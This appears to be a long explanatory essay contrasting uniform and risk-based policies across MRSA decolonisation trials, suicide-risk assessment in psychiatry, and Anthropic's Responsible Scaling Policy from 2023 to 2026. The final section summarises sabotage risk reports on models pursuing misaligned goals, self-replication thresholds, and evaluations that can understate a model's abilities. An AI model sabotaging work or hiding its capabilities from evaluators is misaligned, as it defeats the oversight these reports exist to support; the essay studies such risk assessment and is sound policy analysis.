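- **Treat everyone.** Staff stopped swabbing new arrivals. Every patient got the nasal ointment for five days and a chlorhexidine wash every day of the ICU stay. Staff still took contact precautions with patients they knew to have MRSA.

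The main outcome was the number of MRSA clinical cultures, meaning samples that a doctor ordered for a patient's care and that grew MRSA. The table gives rates per 1,000 patient-days before and during the trial. The hazard ratio compares the risk during the trial with the risk before it, so 0.63 means the risk fell by 37%.

| | Screen and isolate | Screen, isolate and treat carriers | Treat everyone |
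|---|---|---|---|
| MRSA clinical cultures, rate | 3.4 → 3.2 | 4.3 → 3.2 | 3.4 → 2.1 |
| MRSA clinical cultures, hazard ratio | 0.92 | 0.75 | **0.63** |
| Bloodstream infections from any pathogen, rate | 4.2 → 4.1 | 4.8 → 3.7 | 6.1 → 3.6 |
| Bloodstream infections from any pathogen, hazard ratio | 0.99 | 0.78 | **0.56** |
| MRSA bloodstream infections, hazard ratio | 1.23 | 1.23 | 0.72 |

Treating everyone reduced MRSA cultures by 37% and bloodstream infections by 44%. It did significantly better on bloodstream infections than either treating only carriers or screening and isolation. On MRSA cultures, Huang and colleagues report a significant advantage only over screening and isolation, so the evidence for treating everyone rather than only carriers is weaker for MRSA than for infections in general. MRSA bloodstream infections were too rare to show whether the three policies differed, and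 the trial was too small to detect even fairly large differences in deaths.

Staff had to treat 99 patients to prevent one bloodstream infection. Piepenbrink, Abrantes-Figueiredo and colleagues (2025), in *Universal MRSA Decolonization of Critically Ill Patients*, put the extra hospital cost of a bloodstream infection from a central line (a catheter in a large vein) at $43,975. At that price, treating everyone pays for itself if it costs less than about $440 per patient. The whole trial cost less than $3 million. Even if all of that had been spent on the treat-everyone group, it would come to about $115 per patient in that group. The treatment also did little harm. Seven patients in the trial had a mild rash or itching, which went away when they stopped using the chlorhexidine cloths.

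However, the hospitals that treated everyone ended the trial with 3.6 bloodstream infections per 1,000 patient-days, almost the same as the 3.7 in the hospitals that treated only carriers. They had improved more because they started from a much higher rate, which weakens the result, since an unusually high rate often falls without intervention. Huang and colleagues attribute the high rate to a lasting cause, because three of the four hospitals that performed transplants were by chance in this group. They also point out that MRSA cultures fell from 3.4 to 2.1 in these hospitals and from 3.4 to 3.2 in those that only screened and isolated patients, a difference that a bad starting year can't easily explain.

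Edmond and Wenzel drew a broader conclusion from the trial in an accompanying editorial entitled "Screening inpatients for MRSA—case closed", described in *Large study finds no need for ICU MRSA screening* by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service. But every hospital in the trial used screening, decolonisation or both. *A response to "Screening and isolation to control methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus"* objects that the screen-and-isolate hospitals were already doing this before the trial, so their unchanged results cannot show that it was useless. The US Department of Veterans Affairs began screening all its hospital patients in 2007, isolating carriers and promoting hand hygiene. According to Popovich and colleagues, its hospital-onset MRSA infections had fallen by 66% by 2017, compared with 19% for infections with *S. aureus* that methicillin can still kill. There was no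 control group, but the gap suggests that measures aimed at MRSA contributed.

### What the swab missed

Part of the advantage of treating everyone came from preventing infections by bacteria other than MRSA. Chlorhexidine kills many species that put intensive care patients at risk. *A response to "Screening and isolation"* notes that common skin bacteria accounted for the vast majority of the bloodstream infections prevented. These bacteria are often less dangerous than MRSA, but they can still cause severe infections in people with weak immune systems. A hospital that treats only MRSA carriers leaves most other patients exposed to these bacteria.

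Screening for all *S. aureus*, not only MRSA, still misses many of the patients who later fall ill. *Targeted Staphylococcus aureus decolonization in acute inpatient and intensive care settings* (DiTullio, Takats and Hochman, 2022) describes a New York hospital that screened this way and flagged 23% of patients. Invasive infections developed in 12% of flagged patients and 2.1% of the rest, so the screen did separate high-risk from low-risk patients. But the unflagged group was nearly three times as large and had 265 of the 801 infections, so the screen's sensitivity for later infection was about 67%.

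Treating only carriers also loses some of its benefit while staff wait for swab results. In a surgical ICU in Taipei, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of active screening for methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus (MRSA) and decolonization*, found that results took an average of 2.5 days after admission. About a third of patients never had a swab because they died or moved to another ward too soon. Six patients caught MRSA infections in hospital during the programme, and five of them had tested negative on arrival. Some may have picked up the bacterium later, which a single admission swab cannot detect. Repeating the swab only partly solves this problem. Rooney, Lancaster and colleagues (2024), in *Staphylococcal aureus outbreaks in neonatal intensive care units*, cite a programme that swabbed newborns every week, in which 42% of the MRSA infections occurred in babies with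 no earlier positive swab.

A positive result also has to lead to treatment. In the New York hospital, only 16% of carriers who stayed at least three days completed their decolonisation, and 64% received none. The REDUCE MRSA hospitals gave the ointment to 91% of carriers where they treated only carriers, and to 86% of all patients where they treated everyone. Treating everyone therefore worked better even though staff applied it slightly less consistently.

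Screening still appears to have some value. In Taipei, MRSA infections fell from 3.58 to 0.42 per 1,000 patient-days when the programme began, rose to 2.21 when its funding ran out, and fell to 0.18 when it resumed. Before the programme, staff had treated only patients whose clinical cultures grew MRSA, so the falls suggest that finding and treating carriers without symptoms helped, at least in a unit where MRSA was common.

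### The same treatment on general wards

After REDUCE MRSA, HCA told all its hospitals to treat everyone in intensive care. But most hospital infections occur outside ICUs, because many more patients are on other wards. *Chlorhexidine versus routine bathing to prevent multidrug-resistant organisms and all-cause bloodstream infections* (Huang, Septimus and colleagues, 2019) reports the ABATE Infection trial, which tested whether the policy would also work on ordinary medical and surgical wards. The trial covered 53 hospitals and about 340,000 patients over 21 months. Half the hospitals kept their usual bathing routine. The others gave every patient chlorhexidine for washing but gave mupirocin only to known MRSA carriers, so the policy was uniform for chlorhexidine and stratified for mupirocin.

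Using chlorhexidine made no significant difference. Cultures of MRSA or VRE (vancomycin-resistant enterococcus, another drug-resistant bacterium) fell by 21% from baseline in the hospitals that used it, but they also fell by 13% in the others. Bloodstream infections fell by 10% and 4% respectively. Without the comparison group, the 21% fall would have looked like a success. *Impact of Universal Decolonization in Intensive Care Units* (Nix, Stover and colleagues, 2026) describes a Mississippi hospital where *S. aureus* infections fell from 5.36 to 2.47 per 1,000 patient-days after staff began giving every ICU patient mupirocin. That report had no comparison group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Treating everyone also did not eliminate the delay there, since patients waited a median of two days for treatment.

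The ward results differed for patients with central lines or similar devices, which give bacteria a way through the skin. Among these patients, the treatment reduced bloodstream infections by 32% and MRSA or VRE cultures by 37% compared with usual care. They made up 10% of patients in the usual-care hospitals but had 56% of the bloodstream infections there.

Huang and colleagues chose to analyse patients with devices separately after seeing the overall result, so the effect in this subgroup may be exaggerated, although the findings remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If infections fell by 32% in a group that accounts for 56% of them, the total should fall by about 18% even if nobody else benefits. The actual difference was 6%. Either the treatment helped patients with devices less than the subgroup result suggests, or the overall result understates the benefit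 by chance. The trial also cannot show what would happen if staff washed only patients with devices, because washing everyone reduces the bacteria that those patients pick up from their neighbours.

Still, differences in patients' risk of infection explain much of the contrast between the two trials. Susan Huang, who led both, said ward patients in general are "at much, much less risk of infection", according to Relias Media. In the usual-care hospitals, 2.7% of patients with devices had a bloodstream infection, against 0.23% of the others. If the treatment prevents 32% of infections, staff have to treat about 116 patients with devices to prevent one infection, close to the 99 in intensive care. They would have to treat about 1,350 patients without devices, even on the generous assumption that the treatment works equally well for them.

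A hospital could use the same sorting rule in intensive care, but it would exclude far fewer patients. In the Taipei ICU, about half the patients had a central line, and many of the rest were also vulnerable because of recent surgery or severe illness. When nearly everyone is at high risk, sorting avoids little treatment and each missed case does serious harm. On the wards, a small group of patients had most of the infections, and staff could identify those patients by looking for a catheter, without taking swabs and waiting for results.

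### Gloves for everyone and screening in nursing homes

A uniform measure may not work even where risk is high. Harris, Pineles and colleagues (2013), in *Universal glove and gown use and acquisition of antibiotic-resistant bacteria*, assigned 20 ICUs with 26,180 patients either to have staff wear gloves and gowns with everyone or to continue usual care. Under usual care, staff wore them mainly with patients known to carry resistant bacteria. The researchers swabbed patients on arrival and departure to see who had acquired MRSA or VRE in between.

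Acquisitions of MRSA or VRE fell from 21.4 to 16.9 per 1,000 patient-days in the units where staff wore gloves with every patient, and from 19.0 to 16.3 in the others. The difference between these declines was not statistically significant. Acquisitions of MRSA alone, a secondary outcome, fell more with universal gloving, but there was no benefit for VRE. Harris and colleagues say other researchers should replicate the MRSA result before anyone relies on it.

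Universal gloving also led staff to enter patients' rooms less often (4.28 times an hour instead of 5.24) and to clean their hands more often on leaving (78% of the time instead of 63%). Adverse events did not increase, although fewer visits could mean less care. These changes in behaviour make it harder to tell how much of any benefit came from the gloves themselves.

*Standard precautions (SP) vs 'search-and-destroy' strategy* (Bellini, Petignat and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of the opposite change, adding measures for carriers to a uniform policy, in 104 nursing homes in the Swiss canton of Vaud. All the homes used standard precautions, and half also screened all residents, decolonised the carriers and disinfected their surroundings. After a year, the share of residents carrying MRSA had fallen from 8.9% to 5.8% in the homes that screened, and from 8.9% to 6.6% in the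 homes using standard precautions alone. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

The benefit was small for two reasons. First, treatment worked for only about 40% of carriers, because the homes screened 87% of residents, treated 76% of the carriers they found, and cleared the bacterium from 61% of those they treated. Second, carriers often lost the bacterium without treatment. At the end, 55% of the original carriers in the comparison homes no longer tested positive, against 65% in the homes that screened. The trial had only about an even chance of detecting the effect its planners expected, so it does not rule out a modest benefit. But no resident in either group had an invasive MRSA infection during the year, so screening had little harm to prevent. The canton stopped routine screening in 2012, and *Universal screening and decolonization for control of MRSA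 in nursing homes* (2017) reports that a five-year follow-up gave no reason to resume it.

Treating all residents may work better than treating only carriers. CIDRAP's *Decolonization strategy cut infection-related hospitalizations in nursing homes, trial finds* describes the Protect trial, in which 14 Californian homes washed every resident with chlorhexidine and regularly applied an iodine-based antiseptic to their noses, while 14 others kept their usual routines. Treating everyone reduced hospital stays for infection. EBSCO's *Decolonizing Nursing Homes One Chlorhexidine Bath at a Time* gives 9.7 as the number needed to treat to prevent one such stay, but doubts that ordinary homes could match the result. *The impending pandemic of resistant organisms* notes that the treatment homes received training sessions and coaching calls that the comparison homes did not, so better general hygiene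 could explain some of the difference. The Swiss trial measured the number of carriers, whereas the Californian one measured hospital stays, so their results do not contradict each other.

### Resistance as a cost of treating everyone

Using an antibiotic on everybody gives bacteria more chances to evolve resistance to it. In the REDUCE MRSA hospitals, about one ICU patient in ten had a history of MRSA at baseline, so treating everyone meant giving mupirocin ointment to roughly nine patients without such a history for each one with it. If mupirocin stops working, later patients lose its protection, including the carriers who need it most. The simple arithmetic leaves out resistance because it treats the cost of a safeguard as fixed. Zampoli, Pourbozorg and colleagues (2026) note in *Nasal decolonization in total joint arthroplasty* that most economic models of decolonisation do not fully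 account for resistance either.

The evidence on whether treating everyone leads to mupirocin resistance is mixed. Popovich and colleagues report that tests of thousands of MRSA samples from the REDUCE MRSA trial found no emergence of resistance. But resistance can develop slowly, so 18 months may be too short to detect it, and a meta-analysis they cite found that high-level resistance has been rising worldwide. Zampoli and colleagues put mupirocin resistance at about 10% in *S. aureus* generally and 15% in MRSA. Most hospital laboratories do not routinely test for it, so a hospital could lose much of the treatment's benefit without noticing. Rooney and colleagues report that treating every baby led to resistance in some neonatal units.

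Chlorhexidine is less of a worry at present. Laboratory researchers often classify a bacterium as resistant if it survives 8 micrograms per millilitre, but the washing cloths apply 20,000. Researchers have looked for resistance in clinical trials and found none.

Hospitals can keep a uniform policy without the antibiotic by using an antiseptic in the nose as well. In a trial of joint and spine surgery that Zampoli and colleagues describe, mupirocin cleared the bacterium from 92% of noses, while the antiseptic povidone-iodine cleared it from only 54%. Yet among patients who followed the protocol, deep *S. aureus* infections occurred after five of 763 operations with mupirocin and none of 776 with povidone-iodine. The antiseptic works for hours rather than weeks, which may be long enough for an operation but is less suited to a long stay in intensive care.

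Hospitals could also limit resistance by treating fewer patients, though how much protection this would sacrifice depends on the drug. Chlorhexidine washing without mupirocin has had mixed results even in intensive care. Popovich and colleagues report that one trial of washing every ICU patient found 28% fewer bloodstream infections. *Pathogenesis-Targeted Preventive Strategies for Multidrug Resistant Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia* describes another trial in which infections were only 6% lower, a difference that chance could easily explain.

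### What hospitals are advised to do

The US practice recommendations by Popovich and colleagues, dated 2022 and published in 2023, follow the trials in choosing a policy for each setting. In adult ICUs, they advise decolonising everyone and rate the evidence as high quality. On other wards, they advise it for known MRSA carriers with central lines or similar devices, on evidence of moderate quality. Before operations that implant hardware, they advise screening patients and treating carriers, but accept treating everyone as an alternative. All of these are additional measures for hospitals where basic ones, such as hand hygiene and cleaning, have not controlled MRSA. The additional measures also include staff wearing gloves and gowns with every ICU patient, although the overall trial result for this was not significant.

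The advice for wards is to treat only known carriers with devices, but staff in ABATE Infection, the trial behind it, washed every patient who had a device. Fewer than 3% of all ward patients had a known history of MRSA or VRE, so the advice leaves out most of the patients in whom the benefit appeared. According to Medical Xpress' *Infection control technique may reduce infections* (2019), HCA decided to adopt the treatment for patients with devices across nearly 180 hospitals, without restricting it to MRSA carriers.

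Guidance differs on precautions for known carriers. *Gloving in medicine*, a 2025 review, notes that US and European guidance still recommends gloves and gowns with these patients, while Switzerland and France no longer recommend routine gloves. *Targeted vs Standard Contact Precautions and Transmission of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* (2026), a pilot trial in one ICU, compared a more selective version of the precautions with the standard one. It found similar infection rates, but the selective version reduced spending on gowns, gloves and disposable stethoscopes by only about 2%.

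Opinion in joint replacement has moved towards treating everyone. Between 20% and 30% of patients awaiting orthopaedic surgery carry *S. aureus*, and every joint-replacement patient receives an implant that bacteria can infect. Zampoli and colleagues favour universal treatment because screening misses carriers and results can arrive too late, though they say the best strategy is not yet clear. An international consensus meeting in 2025 recommended nasal decolonisation for all patients having major orthopaedic surgery, preferably with an antiseptic instead of an antibiotic.

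## Why psychiatry moved away from suicide-risk categories

Mental health services have long sorted patients by suicide risk. After an episode of self-harm, for example, staff would use a questionnaire or their own judgement to rate the patient as low, medium or high risk. But psychiatrists have no sign for suicide comparable to a catheter, which staff on a general ward can look for to find many of the patients most likely to get a bloodstream infection.

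A high suicide-risk rating typically led to admission to a psychiatric ward, close observation by nurses, or more urgent and frequent treatment in the community, according to *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Patients with a low rating got less intensive aftercare, and in some services the rating determined whether they got treatment at all. Hospitals also rated patients in different ways. *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items in the prediction of repetition* cites a survey that found more than 20 different tools in 32 English hospitals.

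### Two large errors at once

*Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies covering 315,309 people. All had received psychiatric care or come to hospital after self-harm, and 3,114 died by suicide. Each study combined several characteristics, such as earlier suicide attempts, depression and substance use, to define a high-risk group. Over an average of about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others.

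The categories therefore carried some information. The odds of suicide were nearly five times as high in the high-risk group. But the pooled sensitivity was only 56%, so 44% of the suicides occurred among patients in the lower-risk groups. The specificity was 79%. Applied to 10,000 patients, 2% of whom will die by suicide (a base rate that roughly fits the pooled results), these figures give:

| | Died by suicide | Did not | Total |
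|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 112 | 2,058 | 2,170 |
| Lower risk | 88 | 7,742 | 7,830 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

About 95% of the high-risk patients are false positives, because suicide is rare and the test wrongly flags a fifth of the patients who will not die by suicide. The test also misses many deaths, because the lower-risk group is more than three times as large and its members still have a risk of about 1%, which is Rose's point about many people at small risk. Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other.

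*Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2018) pooled 128 evaluations of questionnaires, biological tests and statistical scales from 70 studies. The positive predictive value for suicide, meaning the share of people classed as high-risk who went on to die by suicide, was 5.5%. The paper also repeats Pokorny's calculation for a psychiatric unit where 0.5% of patients died by suicide each year. Even an imaginary test with a sensitivity and specificity of 99% would have a positive predictive value of only 33% there. With a more realistic sensitivity of 50% and specificity of 90%, the value would be about 2%.

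Risk categories also seem to do little to predict repeated self-harm, even though it is much more common than suicide and so should be easier to predict usefully. Across all the evaluations that Carter and colleagues pooled, 26.3% of flagged patients harmed themselves again. In the best-conducted evaluations, 16.1% did, almost the same as the 16.3% repetition rate within a year among all patients treated in hospital for self-harm. The last two figures come from different groups of patients, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to treat flagged patients differently from others treated for self-harm.

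Large and colleagues found signs that researchers had left weaker results unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the pooled odds ratio from 4.84 to 3.18. On the other hand, treatment may have saved some of the patients whom staff considered high risk, which would make the rating look less accurate than it was. Results varied widely between studies, and no study followed patients for less than a month or tested the informal judgement that clinicians use every day.

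Evidence on staff's judgement of suicide risk comes mainly from patients who died. NHS England's guidance *Staying safe from suicide* (April 2025) reports that staff had assessed 80% of mental health patients who died by suicide as low or no risk at their last contact. *Suicide risk assessment in a large public mental health service* (Wyder, Ray and colleagues, 2021) examined 68 patients who died within 31 days of contact with one service. Staff had formally assessed about 70% of them, and classified 75% as low risk and nobody as high risk.

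These percentages measure something different from the 44% in the pooled studies, so they aren't necessarily worse. To judge how well the ratings worked, we would also need to know what share of all patients staff rated low. If staff rate 95% of patients as low risk and 80% of the deaths occur in that group, the remaining patients still have nearly five times the risk of those rated low. A rating can therefore be informative even when most deaths follow a low one, but a low rating is still a poor reason to send someone home.

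### An assessment for everyone

Since 2011, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, has advised against using scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. Its current guideline, *Self-harm* (2022), applies the same advice to overall ratings of low, medium or high risk. It also tells staff not to use either to decide who should get treatment or who can go home.

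A mental health professional should carry out a psychosocial assessment as soon as possible after every episode of self-harm, instead of assigning the person to a risk category. The professional tries to understand why the person self-harmed and what support they need. They discuss the person's history, current problems that could change, upcoming events that might make things harder, and sources of strength such as family support. Together they draw up a care plan, and the person gets a copy. Every assessment includes a "risk formulation", which describes concerns about the person's safety alongside their strengths and difficulties rather than giving a score.

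NICE also tries to stop other tests from becoming barriers to care. For example, it says staff should not use a patient's alcohol level to delay the assessment. In *Rationale and impact*, the guideline committee explains that such tests do not accurately show whether a patient can take part, and that relying on them could wrongly deny the patient an assessment.

Every patient gets the same assessment, but the care that follows varies. General practitioners should give priority to referring patients whose distress or suicidal intent is increasing, and hospital staff decide case by case who needs close observation. Staff still have to distinguish between patients, but they do so by judging what each person needs now. They can discuss that judgment with the patient and revise it the next day, which they can't do with a prediction about the next five years.

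The committee gave two main reasons for rejecting risk categories. Denying care because of an inaccurate rating could increase self-harm and distress, and a category implies that risk is fixed, although it changes. NHS England puts the second point more strongly, saying that suicidal impulses can shift in minutes. It calls static risk categories "unacceptable" but acknowledges that they are still widespread, partly because of a belief that they protect staff from liability.

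NICE had better evidence against the old system than for many details of the new one. Its review of models of care found that specialist assessment reduced repeated self-harm over 12 months, but good studies were scarce, so many of the details rest on the committee's experience. Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that the review behind the advice on risk tools included very little evidence and that NICE's conclusions were too definite. Their criticism is fair when applied to any general claim that tools cannot predict suicide. It is weaker against the rule that patients should not be discharged on the basis of a low rating, because Large and colleagues independently found that many of the deaths occur in the lower-risk groups.

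### Predictions from health records

Computers can now search millions of health records for patterns that no questionnaire would capture. Large and colleagues mention an early success with US soldiers who had been in psychiatric hospital. A machine-learning model identified a group of them whose odds of suicide were 22 times those of the rest. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, describe some criticisms of prediction as outdated given newer evidence and methods.

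Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of machine-learning models published between 2015 and 2025. For suicide, the pooled sensitivity was 45% and the specificity 95%. With 0.7% of patients dying by suicide in a year, the positive predictive value was 6%. For self-harm, sensitivity was 82% in studies that started with known cases and a comparison group, a design that tends to exaggerate accuracy, and 46% in studies that followed whole groups of patients. Only three studies had a low risk of bias overall.

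Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are no better than the old scales and too inaccurate to decide who gets treatment. But if the models worked equally well on the 10,000 patients in the table, they would flag 580 people instead of 2,170, and about 16% of those flagged would die by suicide instead of 5%. They would also miss 110 deaths instead of 88. Part of the difference comes from the high cut-off that most of these models use. The models would be better than the old scales for choosing a small group to offer extra help, but worse for identifying patients who could safely be discharged.

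The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a model in the first way in its REACH VET programme, which began nationally in 2017. Every month the model estimates suicide risk for everyone who has used the department's health services in the past two years, and flags the top 0.1% at each facility. *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* reports that this was about 6,800 people a month in 2021. A coordinator alerts each patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient to offer more support, such as a plan for staying safe in a crisis.

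*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this helped. Flagged patients often improve anyway, because the model tends to flag them at a bad time. The study therefore compared them with patients just below the cut-off, and with patients who would have qualified for either group before the programme existed. Flagged patients kept more appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. The share with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 5 percentage points more than expected after adjustment for age and sex, or by 2 points without adjustment, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It could be an underestimate, since clinicians who watch a patient more closely may record more attempts.

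Neither that study nor a larger follow-up found a reduction in deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years. They estimated that suicide was 25% higher with the programme at 12 months (uncertainty range: 6% lower to 67% higher) and 8% lower at 24 months (32% lower to 24% higher). They calculate that they would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year, and they had about 247,000. The programme might therefore save some lives even though the study was too small to show it, but the 12-month result does not support a large benefit.

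The programme flagged too few patients to have prevented many of the department's suicides. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* found that the model missed 98.1% of suicide deaths. Flagged patients accounted for about 19 times their proportionate share of the deaths, but saving every one of them would have prevented only about 2% of the total. The positive predictive value was 0.05%, meaning that one flagged patient in 2,000 died by suicide. A figure that low could not justify admitting people against their will, but it is much easier to defend as a reason for a clinician to review someone's care and phone them, especially as the model supplements ordinary clinical assessments instead of replacing them.

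### When a low score means less care

The number of false alarms a service can accept depends on what it does with flagged patients. Carter and colleagues say that involuntary admission would need a very high positive predictive value, because it is expensive and intrusive, can damage a person's job and social standing, and has unclear benefits. With the old scales, a hospital that admitted all 2,170 high-risk patients in the table would admit about 18 people who were not going to die by suicide for each one who was. A service can accept many more false alarms if it offers a short course of therapy in the community, since this is unlikely to hurt people who do not need it.

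Economic analysis supports using an imperfect test to decide who is offered cheaper forms of help. Spittal and colleagues describe a simulation in which contacting and following up flagged patients could be cost-effective if the test had a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of at least 17%. For cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, the sensitivity had to be at least 36%. The pooled machine-learning models meet both standards. At a base rate of 0.7%, a test that only just met the standard for contact and follow-up would have a positive predictive value of about 2%.

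Spittal and colleagues reply that a test with a sensitivity below 50% misses more cases than it finds, and that many of the people it misses could have benefited from the same help. Suppose a treatment prevents a quarter of the suicides in each group in the table (an invented figure). Treating the high-risk group prevents 28 deaths, or one for about every 78 people treated. Treating everyone else as well prevents another 22, or one for about every 356 people treated. If the treatment is cheap and safe, treating both groups is probably worthwhile and the service does not need the rating. If the treatment is so expensive or scarce that the service can treat only the high-risk group, the rating helps it decide where to start.

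Carter and colleagues favour the uniform approach for hospital patients who have self-harmed. Some therapies and brief follow-up contacts reduce repeated self-harm, with no need to select high-risk patients first. Carter and colleagues would prioritise short, inexpensive treatments with few side effects, because about 84% of these patients will not repeat self-harm within a year.

The most dangerous use of a risk rating is to withhold care from people with low scores. Spittal and colleagues cite a study in which the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days, nearly ten times their share. That result is valuable to a service deciding who should get a few extra appointments. But the other 95% of patients accounted for 52% of the suicides. Patients whose risk the rating missed would lose only the extra appointments if the service kept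 its usual care for everyone, but they may lose the only help they would have received if it discharges people for having low scores.

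## Anthropic's safety levels from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts AI models into risk categories. It was the first framework of its kind. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

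If tests showed that a model had reached a dangerous ability, the policy required Anthropic to have matching safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic called the steps AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little practical help beyond what a search engine could find. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously at a low level. Anthropic left ASL-4 to be defined later.

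The company was to pause if the safeguards for the next level were not ready. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

The safety levels depended on testing. Anthropic originally planned a full round of tests every three months, with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines training computation with gains in efficiency). Its policy page lists where the first year fell short (Anthropic, 2026). One round finished three days late, which hardly matters. More seriously, some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. A model tested that way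 can look weaker than it is, which lowers the test's sensitivity. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold margin.

### From "has it passed?" to "can we rule it out?"

In Version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024), Anthropic replaced the tests it had specified in advance with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from each capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which includes a changelog of every revision, explains that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger a warning well below the level that mattered.

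Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have automatically moved up a safety level. In 2024, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, and made the threshold a checkpoint for more testing. Version 2.0 of the policy also redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards instead of a class of models, so a model could need stronger protection against one danger without needing it against all of them.

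Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this capability in every earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 had the capability, but it could not rule it out. The safeguards included filters on dangerous requests and stronger security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

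A rule-out standard accepts false positives in order to avoid false negatives. Suppose a developer has 20 models (the figures are invented). Its experts give ten of them a 1% chance each of having passed a threshold, six a 20% chance and four an 80% chance. The developer could upgrade the safeguards only on models that have probably passed, or on every model whose chance it cannot put below 5%. On average, the results would be:

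| Rule | Models upgraded | Needless upgrades | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade if the model has probably passed | 4 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Upgrade unless passing is ruled out | 10 | 5.6 | 0.1 |

The second rule adds six upgrades, of which 4.8 are needless and 1.2 avoid misses. The six are worth their cost if the safeguards in each dangerous model prevent harm worth more than five times the price of one upgrade. That condition is easy to meet when the harm is a biological attack. Hospitals reason the same way when they isolate patients with suspected tuberculosis.

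Anthropic decided both whether a model needed the higher standard and what the standard contained. Eight days before it released Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, which is more likely to happen through a trick that works on every request than through theft by one of a few employees. That may well be right, but a developer that writes the standard, runs the test and pays for the safeguards can make an upgrade cheaper just before it has to carry it out.

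### A threshold that became hard to rule out

The next difficulty came with version 2.2's threshold for AI research, "AI R&D-4", which a model crossed if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to make an affirmative case that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them.

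Anthropic first wrote such a case as practice, in a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by the models it had deployed by that summer. The report concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". An internal review and an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, accompanied the report.

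By the time Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, Anthropic had turned its practice of writing sabotage risk reports into a commitment, which covered every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In February 2026, when it published the report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that the model had not crossed the research threshold. But it added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report too, using non-public evidence and its own measurements of the model.

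The new trigger was easier to apply than the old one, because evaluators can check whether a model is clearly stronger than Opus 4.5 by running both on the same tests. Whether a model could replace a junior researcher is hard to settle, because the answer depends on which parts of the job they test and how much help the model gets. The rule still distinguishes between models, since weaker ones need no new report, but an individual frontier model's score against the threshold no longer matters.

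Tests for dangerous abilities can no longer show a model's limits once it can do every task in them. In June 2026, METR (2026) described its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, a more advanced Anthropic model. METR tried to set a quick upper limit on the model's abilities using 38 of its hardest software tasks, but could not. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Because the tasks alone could not settle the question, METR relied partly on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

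If no test can clear a new frontier model, a rule-out standard becomes a uniform policy, because every such model counts as flagged and the test's specificity falls to zero. Testing is still useful for weaker models, which a developer can clear, and for checking whether the safeguards work.

### Version 3

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3, it emphasized a collective action problem as the reason for the change, in which each party would be better off if all acted together but loses by acting alone. The earlier policy had committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened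 but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The rewrite therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, sets out four thresholds:

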